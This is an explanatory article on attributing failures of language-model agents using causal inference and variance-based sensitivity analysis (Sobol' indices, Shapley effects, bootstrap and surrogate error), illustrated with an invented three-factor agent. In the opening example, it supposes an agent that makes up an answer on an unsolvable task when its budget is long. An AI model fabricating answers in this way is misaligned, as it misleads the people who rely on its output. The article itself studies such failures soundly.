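# Attributing the causes of AI system failures when internal conditions are only partly known

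## What does it mean to attribute a failure, and what can be hidden?

Failure attribution is the task of working out which conditions made a system fail. Engineers do it for bridges and aircraft, and courts do something close to it when a patient blames a drug for an illness. The subject is young in artificial intelligence. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) dates active research on the failures of language-model agents to 2025 and 2026. Such an agent is a program in which a language model works on a task over many steps. It reads the request, picks an action such as a web search, sees the result and picks again. The trace is the record of these steps. When the agent gets something wrong, investigators usually have the task, the settings and at least part of the trace. They rarely know what the model was computing between reading and acting, and they have no record of anything nobody thought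 to log.

We have to define a failure before we can attribute it to causes. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews ways of testing systems such as self-driving cars. It starts from a specification, which describes what the system ought to do, and counts any violation of it as a failure. This gives a failure indicator, a variable F that equals 1 when the system fails and 0 when it does not. For a coding agent, F might equal 1 whenever the finished program fails one of the client's tests. The average of F over many runs is the failure probability. Which runs count as failures depends on the specification we choose. An agent that delivers a correct answer an hour late fails under a specification that includes the deadline, but succeeds under one that only requires a correct answer. The choice also affects which causes we find, because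 late answers and wrong answers may have different causes.

### A three-factor example

A factor is any condition that may contribute to a failure, such as a setting, an input, an internal state or a random disturbance. The following invented example has three factors.

An agent receives a task that is unsolvable (T) with probability 0.2. Its budget of time or steps is long (L) with probability 0.5. The model also has a hidden fault that is active in a given run (H) with probability 0.05. The three events are independent. The agent fails if T and L both hold, or if H holds. For example, it might give up honestly on an impossible task when its budget is short, but make up an answer when it has time to keep trying.

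The table lists the eight possible combinations, with 1 for a condition that holds.

| T | L | H | Probability | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.380 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.380 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.095 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.095 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.020 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.020 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.005 | 1 |

The probabilities in the rows with F = 1 add up to a failure probability of 0.145. This equals 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.05, where the subtraction corrects for the runs that the first two terms count twice.

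### Many failures and one failure

Someone who asks why an agent fails may want to know which factors drive failures across many runs, or what caused one particular failure. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, trace a similar distinction to John Stuart Mill in 1843 and illustrate it with a lawsuit. In 2014 more than three thousand women sued the drug company Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes (general causation) and then that it had caused theirs (specific causation). The court was prepared to consider general causation at the highest dose, 80 mg. In the two cases picked by the plaintiffs for closer attention, it found that the plaintiffs could not establish specific causation.

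In the three-factor example, the two questions have different answers. Shortening every budget would reduce the failure probability from 0.145 to 0.05, while repairing the fault would reduce it only to 0.10, so the budget matters more across many runs. But in a single failed run where the task was solvable, the fault is the whole explanation, because a long budget does harm only on an unsolvable task.

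An action can have no effect on average and still have a large effect in a single case. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, repeat a textbook case in which a player wins $10,000 for predicting a coin flip, calls heads and loses. The average effect of calling heads instead of tails is zero over all flips, but on this flip, calling tails would have won the player $10,000.

Variance-based indices, which divide the variation in F among the factors, apply to the question about many runs. The probability of necessity applies to a single case in which a failure occurred, and is the probability that the failure would not have occurred without a given condition.

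Dawid and Musio also distinguish attribution from backcasting, their term for inferring an unknown past event from a later one. Asking whether the fault was active, given that the agent failed, is backcasting, and ordinary probability can answer it. Attribution asks whether the agent failed because of the fault. Both events may be fully known, with only the relation between them in doubt. In the bottom row of the table, the fault was active but the agent would have failed without it, so establishing that a fault was active does not establish that it caused the failure.

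### Interventions, counterfactuals and confounders

*Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) describes a system as a set of equations, each of which determines one variable from its direct causes and a background disturbance. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. Shah applies this to agents by returning to one step of a recorded run, replacing the action or making the model choose again, and letting the run continue from there.

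A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in a particular run if one condition had been different. Dawid and Musio describe how Pearl's approach calculates this. It uses the observed facts to update beliefs about the background, changes the condition, and recomputes the outcome with the background unchanged. Suppose the trace of a failed run shows an unsolvable task and a long budget but doesn't record whether the fault (H) was active. Those two conditions are enough to cause failure, so the failure is no evidence about H, and the probability that the fault was active stays at 0.05. With a short budget, the run would have succeeded unless the fault was active, so the probability that a short budget would have prevented the failure is 0.95.

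A but-for cause, named after a test used in courts, is a condition without which the failure would not have happened. *DeFA* (2026) gives an example in which a web-browsing agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, a second agent uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and the resulting count appears at step 19. The method attributes the failure to step 16, in agreement with the human annotation. It uses a but-for test of whether a correct alternative at that step would have turned the failure into a success. However, a language model judges this from the written trace, without rerunning anything.

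Software, unlike a patient, can go through the same situation twice, which makes rerunning useful but not conclusive. A language model chooses its actions partly by chance, so a rerun from step 16 makes new random choices at that step and every later one. Shah therefore reports a distribution of outcomes over many reruns. This is good evidence of what tends to happen from that point on, which is an interventional answer, but weaker evidence of what would have happened in the original run with the same random choices. The hypothetical change can also be vague. Dawid and Musio ask whether a patient on 80 mg should be compared with one on no drug or one on 40 mg, and "had the budget been short" raises the same difficulty.

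Records gathered without intervening can also mislead because of confounders, which are conditions that influence both the candidate cause and the outcome. A doctor who gives one of two equally good treatments to the sicker patients will make that treatment look worse. Similarly, an operator who grants long budgets to tasks that look hard will see long budgets and failures together even if the budget does no harm. A confounder that nobody has recorded is called latent. Pearl insists that no statistical test on the records alone can detect or correct confounding, so some causal assumption has to come from outside the data. Many researchers have defined a confounder as a variable associated with both cause and outcome, but that definition also fits an intermediate step on the path from one to the other.

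Reading only failure reports introduces another distortion. Pearl describes Berkson's paradox, in which two independent causes become dependent when one looks only at cases where their common result occurred. In the example, T and H are independent, but among failed runs the fault was active in every run with a solvable task and in fewer than 10% of those with an unsolvable task. An analyst who looked only at failures might conclude that solvable tasks trigger the fault.

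### When the data fix the answer

A quantity is identifiable when the available data and the stated assumptions allow it only one value. In Pearl's formal definition, any two models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same distribution of data must also give the quantity the same value.

If the logs contain only the budget and the outcome, in the three-factor example they would show failures in 24% of long-budget runs and 5% of short-budget runs. The logs would look the same if the budget had no effect and operators gave long budgets to the harder half of the tasks, which failed 24% of the time against 5% for the easier half. Shortening every budget would cut the failure rate to 5% if the budget causes the difference, but would leave it at 14.5% if task difficulty does. More logs of this kind could not distinguish the two explanations. Assigning budgets by coin toss would make the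 budget's effect identifiable, because budgets would no longer depend on task difficulty.

Even that is generally not enough to attribute a single failure. Each run shows the outcome either with the condition or without it, never both, so no data directly show how the two outcomes are related. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) shows that even with the best possible data on the effects of a cause, and some very strong assumptions, the probability that it caused one particular outcome is typically known only to lie within an interval.

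### Chance and ignorance

*Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) defines aleatory uncertainty as inherent variability in what is being studied, which more data cannot remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the observer's limited knowledge and shrinks as that knowledge improves. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) applies the distinction to agents. It treats an ambiguous request as aleatory uncertainty, which the agent should handle by asking a clarifying question, and a fact the model lacks as epistemic uncertainty, which the agent should handle by looking the fact up.

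That illustration doesn't fit the definitions well, since an ambiguity that one question can clear up is reducible. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, make this objection and also argue that the standard definitions contradict each other. Their example is a learner that has narrowed a yes-or-no prediction down to two hypotheses, "certainly yes" and "certainly no". Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but close to zero if it means how many hypotheses remain. They also cite experiments in which estimates of the two uncertainties had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so measures that were supposed to be separate captured nearly the same thing. Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, also find no consensus in their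 field, and propose interpreting a component's uncertainty score by how the rest of the system uses it.

The distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty still applies in failure analysis if one specifies whose uncertainty is meant, and when. Before a run, even someone who knows the whole set-up of the three-factor example can say only that the fault has a 5% chance of being active. This uncertainty is aleatory. After the run, the fault either was or was not active, and the remaining uncertainty is epistemic because the investigator does not know which is true but might find out from further evidence.

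### Four kinds of hidden condition

Investigators can lack the value of a parameter, a record of some state or disturbance, knowledge of the causal structure, or an understanding of recorded internal activity. These gaps need different remedies.

Of the things that can be hidden, missing parameter values are the most familiar to engineers. Li and colleagues consider a structure whose strength averages 50 and whose load averages 20, with standard deviations of 10 and 4. If those four figures are exact, the failure probability is about 0.0027. In practice, engineers estimate them from limited data, and each plausible set of values gives a different failure probability. Similarly, if we know only that the agent's fault is active in between 2% and 10% of runs, its failure probability lies between 0.118 and 0.19. Observing more runs would narrow that range.

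If nobody recorded a system's state or a disturbance during a run, such as whether a fault was active last Tuesday, better logging helps only with the next failure. Shah gives the example of a hosted model, whose answers can vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from the model's choices. Rounding errors depend on the order of the arithmetic, and the computation changes with the number of requests the provider processes together, which users cannot easily see. A single local model with a fixed random seed, by contrast, replayed exactly.

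An investigator may also have every relevant variable in the log and still not know which variables affect which. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, rank causal questions in three layers: associational, interventional and counterfactual, or roughly seeing, doing and imagining. They prove that data from one layer almost never settle the questions of the layer above. Pearl adds that more data tends to reduce the influence of a poor initial guess about an ordinary statistical parameter, but does not correct a wrong causal assumption. The example assumes that L and H are independent. If a long budget gave the fault more chances to become active, shortening budgets would prevent some of the failures that the example attributes to the fault alone.

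Activity that is recorded but not understood is unique to neural networks. Anyone who holds the model can read all its weights, the numbers set by training, and can save its hidden states, the intermediate numbers it computes on a given input. In ordinary software, a programmer chose the variables and can say what they stand for, but nobody chose these numbers. Corso and colleagues count a system as a black box if its function is unknown or "too complex to explicitly reason about", so a large model can be a black box even when it is open to inspection. They also note that formal proofs about small networks generally do not extend to networks with millions or billions of parameters.

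Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a version of this problem in *ReCast*. They used a language model's hidden states to represent the steps of agents' traces, but the states separated the steps where failures began from the other steps only to a limited degree. They therefore trained another network to transform the states into something more useful, which makes sense only if the states contain the information in a form that is hard to read from the raw numbers. An investigator of the three-factor agent could likewise have every number from the failed run saved and still be unable to tell whether H was 1.

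## How does sensitivity analysis find the factors that drive failures?

Sensitivity analysis measures how much each factor contributes to the variation in a system's output. The analyst gives every factor a probability distribution, runs the system many times with values drawn from those distributions, and calculates how much of the spread in the results each factor accounts for. Most of the methods come from engineers who use computer simulations of floods, nuclear plants or aircraft, in which a single run can take days. The methods also work on an AI agent if the analyst can set its conditions and rerun it.

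### Why analyse failures separately?

Engineers usually analyse a continuous output, such as a temperature or a running time, and measure its spread by the variance. This approach can miss the causes of rare failures, because most of the variance comes from ordinary runs. In a hypothetical example, an agent's running time is normally distributed around 60 minutes, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes due to differences in task length. In one run in a thousand, an outside service stalls and adds 100 minutes. The agent fails if it takes longer than 110 minutes. Task length accounts for 91% of the variance in running time, and stalls account for only 9%. But task length alone makes the agent exceed 110 minutes in only about three runs in ten million, so nearly every failure involves a stall.

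Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021) point out in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* that standard methods mostly describe the centre of the output's distribution, while failures lie far from it. The usual solution is to analyse the failure indicator F instead of the continuous output. F has variance p(1 − p), where p is the failure probability, and the analysis divides that variance among the factors. For the agent with the deadline, stalls account for more than 99.9% of the variance.

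The indicator loses some information because it has the same value for a run that finishes one minute late and a run that finishes a day late. Raguet and Marrel (2018), in *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures*, therefore distinguish two kinds of study. Target sensitivity analysis measures how the factors influence whether a failure occurs. Conditional sensitivity analysis measures how the factors influence the output among failed runs only.

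Ranking factors by their influence on whether a system fails can give the opposite order from ranking them by their influence on how severe the failure is. *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent and reliability-oriented sensitivity measures* (Derennes, Morio and Simatos, 2019) gives an example with two independent factors centred on zero, A with variance 1 and B with variance 5. The output equals A until A exceeds 3, after which it equals A plus the absolute value of B. The system fails when the output exceeds 3, so only A determines whether it fails, but B has more influence on how far the output then overshoots. On a scale from 0 to 1, A scored 0.9987 and B scored 0 for influence on whether failure occurs. For influence on the output among failures, A scored 0.078 and B scored 0.769. An engineer should therefore work on A to make failures rarer and on B to make them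 milder.

In the three-factor example, the only output, F, equals 1 in every failed run, so conditional analysis has no variation to divide among the factors. The discussion below covers target analysis.

### Three ways to divide the variance

Three common measures all come from one quantity, the closed index. For any group u of factors, it is

c(u) = Var(P(F = 1 | u)) / (p(1 − p)).

To calculate it, we find the failure probability given each combination of values that the factors in u can have, then divide the variance of these probabilities by the variance of F. The result is the share of the variance in F that knowing the factors in u would explain. It is 0 for an empty group and 1 for a group that fully determines the outcome.

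In the three-factor example, the failure probability is 1 when the hidden fault (H) is active and 0.1 when it is not. Since the fault is active 5% of the time, the variance of these probabilities is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.9² = 0.0385. Dividing this by the variance of F, which is 0.145 × 0.855 = 0.124, gives c(H) = 0.310. The same calculation gives 0.291 for an unsolvable task (T) and 0.073 for a long budget (L). For pairs, it gives 0.655 for T and L, 0.617 for T and H, and 0.387 for L and H.

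The first-order index of a factor X is its closed index alone:

S(X) = c(X).

The total index is what remains after every other factor has explained all it can:

Total(X) = 1 − c(all factors except X).

Reliability engineers often call both of these Sobol' indices, after the mathematician who popularised this decomposition of the variance in the 1990s. The Shapley effect comes from a rule in game theory for sharing a joint gain among players. With d factors, it is

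Sh(X) = (1/d) × Σ [c(u with X) − c(u)] / C(d − 1, |u|),

where the sum runs over every group u that leaves out X, |u| is the number of factors in the group, and C(d − 1, |u|) is the number of groups of that size. An equivalent description is easier to picture. Add the factors one at a time in some order, note how much the closed index rises when X joins, and average the rise over all possible orders. Il Idrissi and colleagues applied this rule to the failure indicator and called the results target Shapley effects.

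Three factors can be added in six orders. Adding T raises the closed index by 0.291 in each of the two orders where T comes first, by 0.582 when only L comes before it, by 0.307 when only H comes before it, and by 0.613 in each of the two orders where it comes last. The average over the six orders is 0.450. The table gives the results for all three factors.

| Factor | First-order index | Total index | Shapley effect |
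|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable task (T) | 0.291 | 0.613 | 0.450 |
| Long budget (L) | 0.073 | 0.383 | 0.225 |
| Hidden fault (H) | 0.310 | 0.345 | 0.325 |
| Sum | 0.674 | 1.341 | 1.000 |

Each column ranks the factors differently: H, T, L by first-order index; T, L, H by total index; and T, H, L by Shapley effect. The rankings differ because an unsolvable task and a long budget do most of their harm together. The first-order indices leave out the variance from such combinations, so they add up to only 0.674. The total indices count it once for every factor involved, so they add up to more than 1. The Shapley effects split it equally among those factors and add up to 1.

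### Which ranking to use

The right sensitivity measure depends on the decision. *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes* (Papaioannou and Straub, 2024) recommends the first-order index for deciding which factor to learn about first. If the operator of the three-factor agent could check only one condition before a run, checking for the fault would reduce the uncertainty about failure most.

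The total index is the recommended measure for deciding which factors to ignore. If a factor's total index is close to zero, an analyst can hold it at any value without noticeably changing the predicted failure probability. None of the three factors has a total index that low. The budget's first-order index is only 0.073, but its total index is 0.383, so dropping it from the study would be a mistake.

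Shapley effects are useful when an analyst needs shares that add up to 100%, for instance to report how much of an agent's unreliability is associated with its tasks and how much with its settings. They are less useful for choosing an action, because the budget's share of 0.225 combines its individual effect, half of its interaction with T, and a smaller portion of the interaction among all three factors.

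None of the columns predicts how much a repair would help. Shortening every budget would prevent more failures than repairing the fault, yet the budget comes last in two of the three rankings. The indices measure how much of the variation in outcomes is associated with a factor over its usual range, but a repair moves the factor outside that range. A better way to choose between repairs is to estimate the failure probability after each one.

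### Estimating the indices from runs

Nobody can write down the eight-row table for a real agent, so analysts estimate closed indices by sampling. A common procedure, pick-and-freeze, works as follows for a group u.

1. Draw a value for every factor, run the system and record whether it failed.
2. Keep the values of the factors in u, draw new values for all the others, run the system again and record the result.
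3. Repeat this for N pairs of runs.
4. Take the fraction of pairs in which both runs failed, subtract p², and divide by p(1 − p).

Two unrelated runs of the three-factor agent both fail 2.1% of the time. Two runs with the same value of H both fail 5.95% of the time, because an active fault makes both fail. The difference, 0.0385, equals the variance calculated above for H.

In *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, Demange-Chryst, Bachoc and Morio (2022) report that pick-and-freeze needs 2N runs per group of factors. An older method, which fixes some factors and redraws the others many times, needs N times the number of redraws. With N = 1,000 pairs per group, pick-and-freeze needs 12,000 runs for the six groups that matter in the three-factor example. For ten factors, all first-order and total indices need 20 groups, or 40,000 runs,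 and exact Shapley effects need 1,022 groups, or about two million runs. Analysts usually avoid this by averaging over a random selection of orders, since each order of d factors needs only d − 1 groups. With 30 factors, 100 random orders need at most 2,900 groups, compared with more than a billion for the full formula.

Sensitivity analysis takes more runs when failures are rare. In *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026) give a rule of thumb that if one run in 10,000 fails, it takes about a million runs to estimate even the failure probability to within 10%. In *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples*, Ehre, Papaioannou and Straub (2023) warn that pick-and-freeze on a failure indicator often converges too slowly to be practical.

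The cheaper approach is to learn from the failed runs themselves. By Bayes' rule, the failure probability given a value x of a factor is

P(F = 1 | x) = p × (frequency of x among failures) / (frequency of x among all runs).

In the three-factor example, unsolvable tasks make up 72% of failed runs but only 20% of all runs. The failure probability on an unsolvable task is therefore 0.145 × 0.724 / 0.2 = 0.525, which is half of what we need for the first-order index of T. This method compares the failures with the known frequencies in all runs, because failure reports alone are usually misleading. The first-order index of L is the lowest of the three, even though long budgets appear in 83% of failed runs, more often than unsolvable tasks or active faults. A simple count of failures would rank long budgets first because it ignores that half of all runs have them.

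Collecting enough failures can still be difficult. Engineers use importance sampling, which draws more runs from the conditions where failures are likely and then corrects for the oversampling. Demange-Chryst and colleagues reuse such a sample to estimate Shapley effects without further runs. Another technique approaches failure in stages, keeping the runs with the most extreme outputs and generating new ones near them. This requires a graded output, but many agent tests record only pass or fail.

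### Measuring the influence of a factor nobody can see

Pick-and-freeze on H requires the analyst to observe the fault and hold it fixed, but in practice the fault is hidden. The analyst can still estimate the fault's total index because it equals 1 − c(T and L), and estimating c(T and L) only requires pairs of runs with the same task and budget. If everything else varies freely between the runs in each pair, the analyst can find that 34.5% of the variance involves something other than the task and the budget, without knowing that a fault exists.

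For a real agent, that remainder would also include the effects of the model's random word choices, the load on the provider's servers and anything else that differs between repeated runs. The estimate assumes that the hidden condition varies between runs. If a fault stays active for a whole week of testing, both runs in every pair will share it, and the remainder will not include its effect. The first-order index of H cannot be estimated this way in either case, because nobody can match runs on a condition they cannot see.

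### What dependence does to the indices

All of the above assumes independent factors. Il Idrissi and colleagues explain that when factors are dependent, first-order and total indices no longer divide the variance into separate contributions, because part of it belongs to several factors at once. In a linear model with two correlated inputs, some older measures count the shared variance twice and others leave it out, while the Shapley rule gives each input half of it.

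The analysis can go wrong in a slightly changed version of the three-factor example. Suppose the log also contains a label, "unsolvable", that appears on exactly the unsolvable tasks but has no effect on the agent.

- The first-order index of the label is 0.291, the same as that of T, because knowing one is as good as knowing the other.
- The total indices of T and of the label are both 0, because each adds nothing once the other is known. An analyst who used total indices to discard factors might throw out both.
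- The Shapley effects are 0.198 for T, 0.198 for the label, 0.275 for L and 0.329 for H. Before the label was there, T had the largest Shapley effect, and now it has the smallest.

Shapley effects remain non-negative and add up to 1 even when factors are dependent. However, Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge that a factor with no influence on the output can still have a positive Shapley effect, and that Shapley effects cannot separate the effect of an interaction from the effect of a dependence.

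Ehre and colleagues instead report separate figures for each factor. One is its full contribution, including whatever it shares with related factors, and another is its independent contribution, which is what remains after accounting for those factors. For both T and the label, the full contribution would be 0.291 and the independent contribution 0. The analyst can see from this that the two are redundant, but not which one causes the failures. If the analyst can assign labels at random, the label no longer depends on T and its influence disappears. If only logs are available, identifying the cause requires knowing how the labels were assigned.

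### Other measures of influence

Factors can also be ranked by comparing each factor's distribution in failing runs with its distribution in passing runs. This method dates from 1980 and is the oldest alternative to variance that Raguet and Marrel discuss. For a factor with two values, the comparison is the difference between two percentages. Unsolvable tasks make up 72.4% of failing runs and 11.1% of passing runs, a gap of 61.3 percentage points. The gap is 38.3 points for long budgets and 34.5 points for active faults.

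These equal the total indices, as happens whenever the factors are independent, have two values each, together determine the outcome, and can only make failure more likely. An analyst can then get the total indices from a simple table of passing and failing runs. In general the two measures differ, and Raguet and Marrel point out that comparing one factor at a time makes interactions hard to study. The original version, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, also works poorly for factors whose values have no natural order, such as the choice of model.

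Dependence measures extend this idea by comparing the joint distribution of a factor and the outcome with what it would be if the two were unrelated. The scores from Derennes and colleagues are of this type, and Raguet and Marrel favour such measures partly because analysts can estimate them from existing runs. But analysts cannot add the scores up, because they are not shares of a total.

A third option is the derivative of the failure probability with respect to a factor's frequency, which measures how much the probability changes when the factor becomes slightly more or less common. In the three-factor example, reducing the fault's frequency by one percentage point lowers the failure probability by 0.9 points, compared with 0.475 points for unsolvable tasks and 0.19 for long budgets. The fault is therefore the best target for a small improvement. It is a worse target for a large one, because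 its frequency can fall by only five percentage points, while the frequency of long budgets can fall by fifty.

### Larger problems

Monteiro and colleagues set out to estimate Shapley effects for failures with many dependent factors, since earlier methods typically handled fewer than ten. Their method needs an estimate of p, the known distribution of the factors, and a sample of failures. It uses half of the failures to estimate how the factors are distributed when the system fails. For each failure in the other half, it calculates how many times more common those conditions are among failures than among all runs. The closed index is then

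c(u) = (p / (1 − p)) × (average ratio − 1).

The ratio for the hidden fault is 6.90 in failures where the fault was active and 0.69 in the others. The average over all failures is 2.83, and the formula again gives 0.310.

The researchers tested the method on a linear model with 30 correlated factors and a failure probability of about one in 1,000, using 5,000 failures and 100 random orders. When they repeated the procedure 100 times with new failures, it recovered the reference values well for all but one factor. Estimates from a single sample were somewhat off, which they attribute to the limited number of orders. On a desktop computer, the calculation took an hour and a half with the most accurate of three techniques for estimating distributions and more than 26 hours with the slowest.

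A model of how fast forest fires spread was harder to analyze. It had ten factors, including wind speed and the moisture of dead fuel, which were strongly correlated, and about one run in 10,000 counted as a failure. With 5,400 failures and 200 orders, the three techniques agreed but did not match the reference values, so their agreement was weak evidence of accuracy. Monteiro and colleagues suggest that all three had similar errors in handling a complicated distribution, or that the random orders were a poor selection.

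Two further tests, each with 20 factors, approached the failure region in stages of 10,000 runs. In one of them, the output included a term that grew with a single factor and another that grew with the product of two factors. The single factor mattered a lot for reaching the early, moderate thresholds but not at all in the last stages, while the pair became more important as the thresholds rose. These results describe only the move from one stage to the next, but they illustrate why an analysis of ordinary variation can identify the wrong factors.

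The main practical obstacle is collecting enough failures. At one failure per 1,000 runs, plain sampling would take five million runs to collect 5,000 failures, compared with about 34,500 runs at the failure rate in the three-factor example.

### From neural networks to language models

NASA researchers carried out a related analysis of a neural network that steers an aircraft along a runway. The network uses images from a wing camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line, and a simple controller turns the wheel accordingly. *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, by He, Yu and colleagues, describes SYSAI, a tool that runs a system in simulation and learns to predict when it will fail. After each batch of runs, SYSAI picks the next conditions to test, concentrating on the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour to avoid runs that would only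 confirm what is already clear.

He and colleagues varied the brightness and contrast of the camera and found that the two interacted, with no straight line separating the safe settings from the unsafe ones. They also placed a small black square on the image to imitate dirt on the lens. It made little difference in most positions but severely reduced performance near the horizon or the front wheel. The network was trained on images taken at 9 a.m., and the aircraft's success rate stayed high until about 1 p.m., then fell sharply when the wing began to cast a shadow on the runway. One failure in the brightness and contrast experiment happened because the aircraft ran out of fuel, not because of the camera. A failure indicator based only on the aircraft's final position would count it with the others.

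These results are maps and success rates, not first-order indices or Shapley effects. Raguet and Marrel call this kind of study factor mapping. It identifies which values of a factor lead to failure, whereas target analysis identifies which factors matter. For a designer, knowing that dirt near the horizon is dangerous is probably more useful than a single figure for the importance of dirt. But indices help when there are more than two or three factors, because a map is then hard to read. Later, He and Schumann's *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* extended SYSAI to the objectives that European regulators set for machine learning in aviation, and their *SYSAI for System Health Management* extended it to false alarms and missed faults in diagnosis software.

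Other researchers have calculated variance-based indices for neural networks, mostly to explain outputs in general. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) uses Sobol' indices with a small medical dataset that includes patients' glucose, age and blood pressure. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) uses total indices to measure how much each visual concept influences an image model's decision. In *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, Xiao (2025) extends the estimators to networks with more than 10,000 inputs and warns that sorting inputs into equally likely bins, the usual method, can bias the indices even in large samples.

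Researchers have applied sensitivity analysis much less to language models. *Beyond Importance* (2026) applies a Sobol'-type analysis to the components of transformers, the networks behind most language models. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 50 open models with small prompt changes that should not matter. They found that interactions between parts of the input could change severely even when the model's answer stayed the same. Larger models and models with supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) were less sensitive. But an interaction can be unstable, or a component influential, without the task failing. No published study appears to have calculated first-order indices, total indices or Shapley effects for the failures of a language-model agent.

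An evaluator can easily assign budgets, tools and types of task at random, run the agent a few thousand times and calculate the indices for those factors. Choosing the distribution of tasks and prompts is harder, and every index depends on that choice. If unsolvable tasks made up 2% of the three-factor agent's work instead of 20%, the first-order index of T would fall from 0.291 to 0.079 and that of H would rise from 0.310 to 0.832, even though the agent would be the same.

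## How far can a ranking of factors be trusted?

The rankings in the three-factor example are exact because every probability in it is known. For a real agent, an analyst has to estimate or guess those probabilities. Uncertainty quantification measures how much a result could change if the estimates and guesses are wrong. A ranking can be wrong because the analyst saw too few failures, used a model that takes little compute in place of the real system, guessed how often a condition occurs, or misunderstood how the factors combine. More runs of the same kind reduce only the error from seeing too few failures.

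### Too few failed runs

Suppose an agent fails with probability p, and an analyst estimates p as the fraction of N independent runs that fail. The failure indicator F has variance p(1 − p) in each run, so the average of N indicators has variance p(1 − p)/N. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives the relative error:

√((1 − p) / (Np)).

For p = 0.001, a relative standard error of 10% requires (1 − p)/(Np) = 0.01, so N is 99,900, or about 100,000 runs. The three-factor agent fails far more often, so 590 runs are enough. When failures are rare, the relative standard error is close to one divided by the square root of the number of failures, so 100 failures give about 10% and 25 give about 20%. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction.

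The formula assumes independent runs. An evaluator who runs each of 50 tasks 2,000 times has 100,000 runs, but knows only how the agent performs on those 50 tasks.

An analyst can estimate the failure probability accurately and still rank the factors incorrectly. In the three-factor example, the first-order index is 0.310 for the hidden fault (H) and 0.291 for an unsolvable task (T). Suppose an analyst can observe all three factors, knows how often each occurs, and estimates the indices from 1,000 runs. The estimate of the failure probability, p, will typically be off by about 8%, but T will rank above H in roughly a third of such samples. Reducing this error rate to one sample in twenty takes about 18,000 runs per sample. The long budget (L), with an index of 0.073, will rank last practically every time.

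The bootstrap shows how stable each factor's rank is. The analyst draws N runs at random from the N recorded ones, allowing repeats, then recalculates every index and notes the ranking. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of a factor's positions form an interval for its rank. With 1,000 runs of the three-factor agent, T and H would usually each have an interval from first to second, while L would stay third. According to *Confidence intervals for sensitivity indices using reduced-basis metamodels* (2011), the main advantage of bootstrapping indices is that it needs no further runs of the system.

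Some factors need larger samples than others before their indices stabilize. *Bayesian inference of numerical modeling-based morphodynamics* (2025), a study of a dam-break experiment, repeated its bootstrap 100 times at each sample size. The indices were stable from about 7,000 samples onward, but the number needed varied between factors and between locations in the experiment.

A bootstrap resamples only the runs already collected. If one kind of failure occurs on average once in 2,000 runs, a set of 1,000 runs has a 61% chance of missing it, and then every resample will miss it too. The intervals may look narrow only because the sample doesn't include that failure.

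Better sampling can reduce the computation needed. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) shows sensitivity indices converging faster with quasi-random sequences, which spread test points more evenly than random draws. *Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) reports that rank-based estimators outperformed pick-and-freeze estimators even with small samples.

Importance sampling can save many more runs when the analyst knows which conditions lead to failure. Suppose a fault is active in one run in 500, half of those runs fail, and no other run fails. The failure probability p is then 0.001, and plain sampling needs about 100,000 runs for an error of 10%. An analyst who can switch the fault on could get the same error from 100 runs with the fault active, by multiplying the fraction that fail by 1/500. But this estimate assumes that the one-in-500 figure is correct and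 that nothing else causes failures. The analyst should therefore also sample some runs without the fault, to look for other causes.

### A surrogate in place of the real system

When each run of the system takes a lot of computation, engineers often train a surrogate, a fast statistical model that predicts what the system would do, and calculate the indices from its predictions. *A Bayesian approach for global sensitivity analysis of (multi-fidelity) computer codes* (Le Gratiet, Cannamela and Iooss, 2013) separates two errors in this method. Running the surrogate more times reduces the sampling error, but not the surrogate error, which depends on how well the surrogate imitates the system.

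For example, a linear surrogate of the three-factor agent would add up a separate contribution from each condition, so it could not represent that T and L cause failure only together. Even with plenty of training data, it would give L a total index of 0.11 instead of 0.383. A bootstrap of the surrogate's predictions would give a narrow interval around the wrong value.

A surrogate's small errors matter more when failures are rare. Suppose the true failure probability is 0.001, and a surrogate recognises every failure but also predicts failure in one safe run out of 200. It is more than 99% accurate, but five out of six of its predicted failures are false alarms, so a ranking based on them would mostly describe the surrogate's mistakes.

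Le Gratiet and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a surrogate that gives a probability distribution over the functions that could fit the observed runs. They draw many such functions, calculate the indices for each, and use a bootstrap to include sampling error. The resulting interval covers both the surrogate's error and the sampling error. It is reliable only if the Gaussian process describes the system reasonably well, which is doubtful for an agent whose behaviour changes abruptly when a tool times out.

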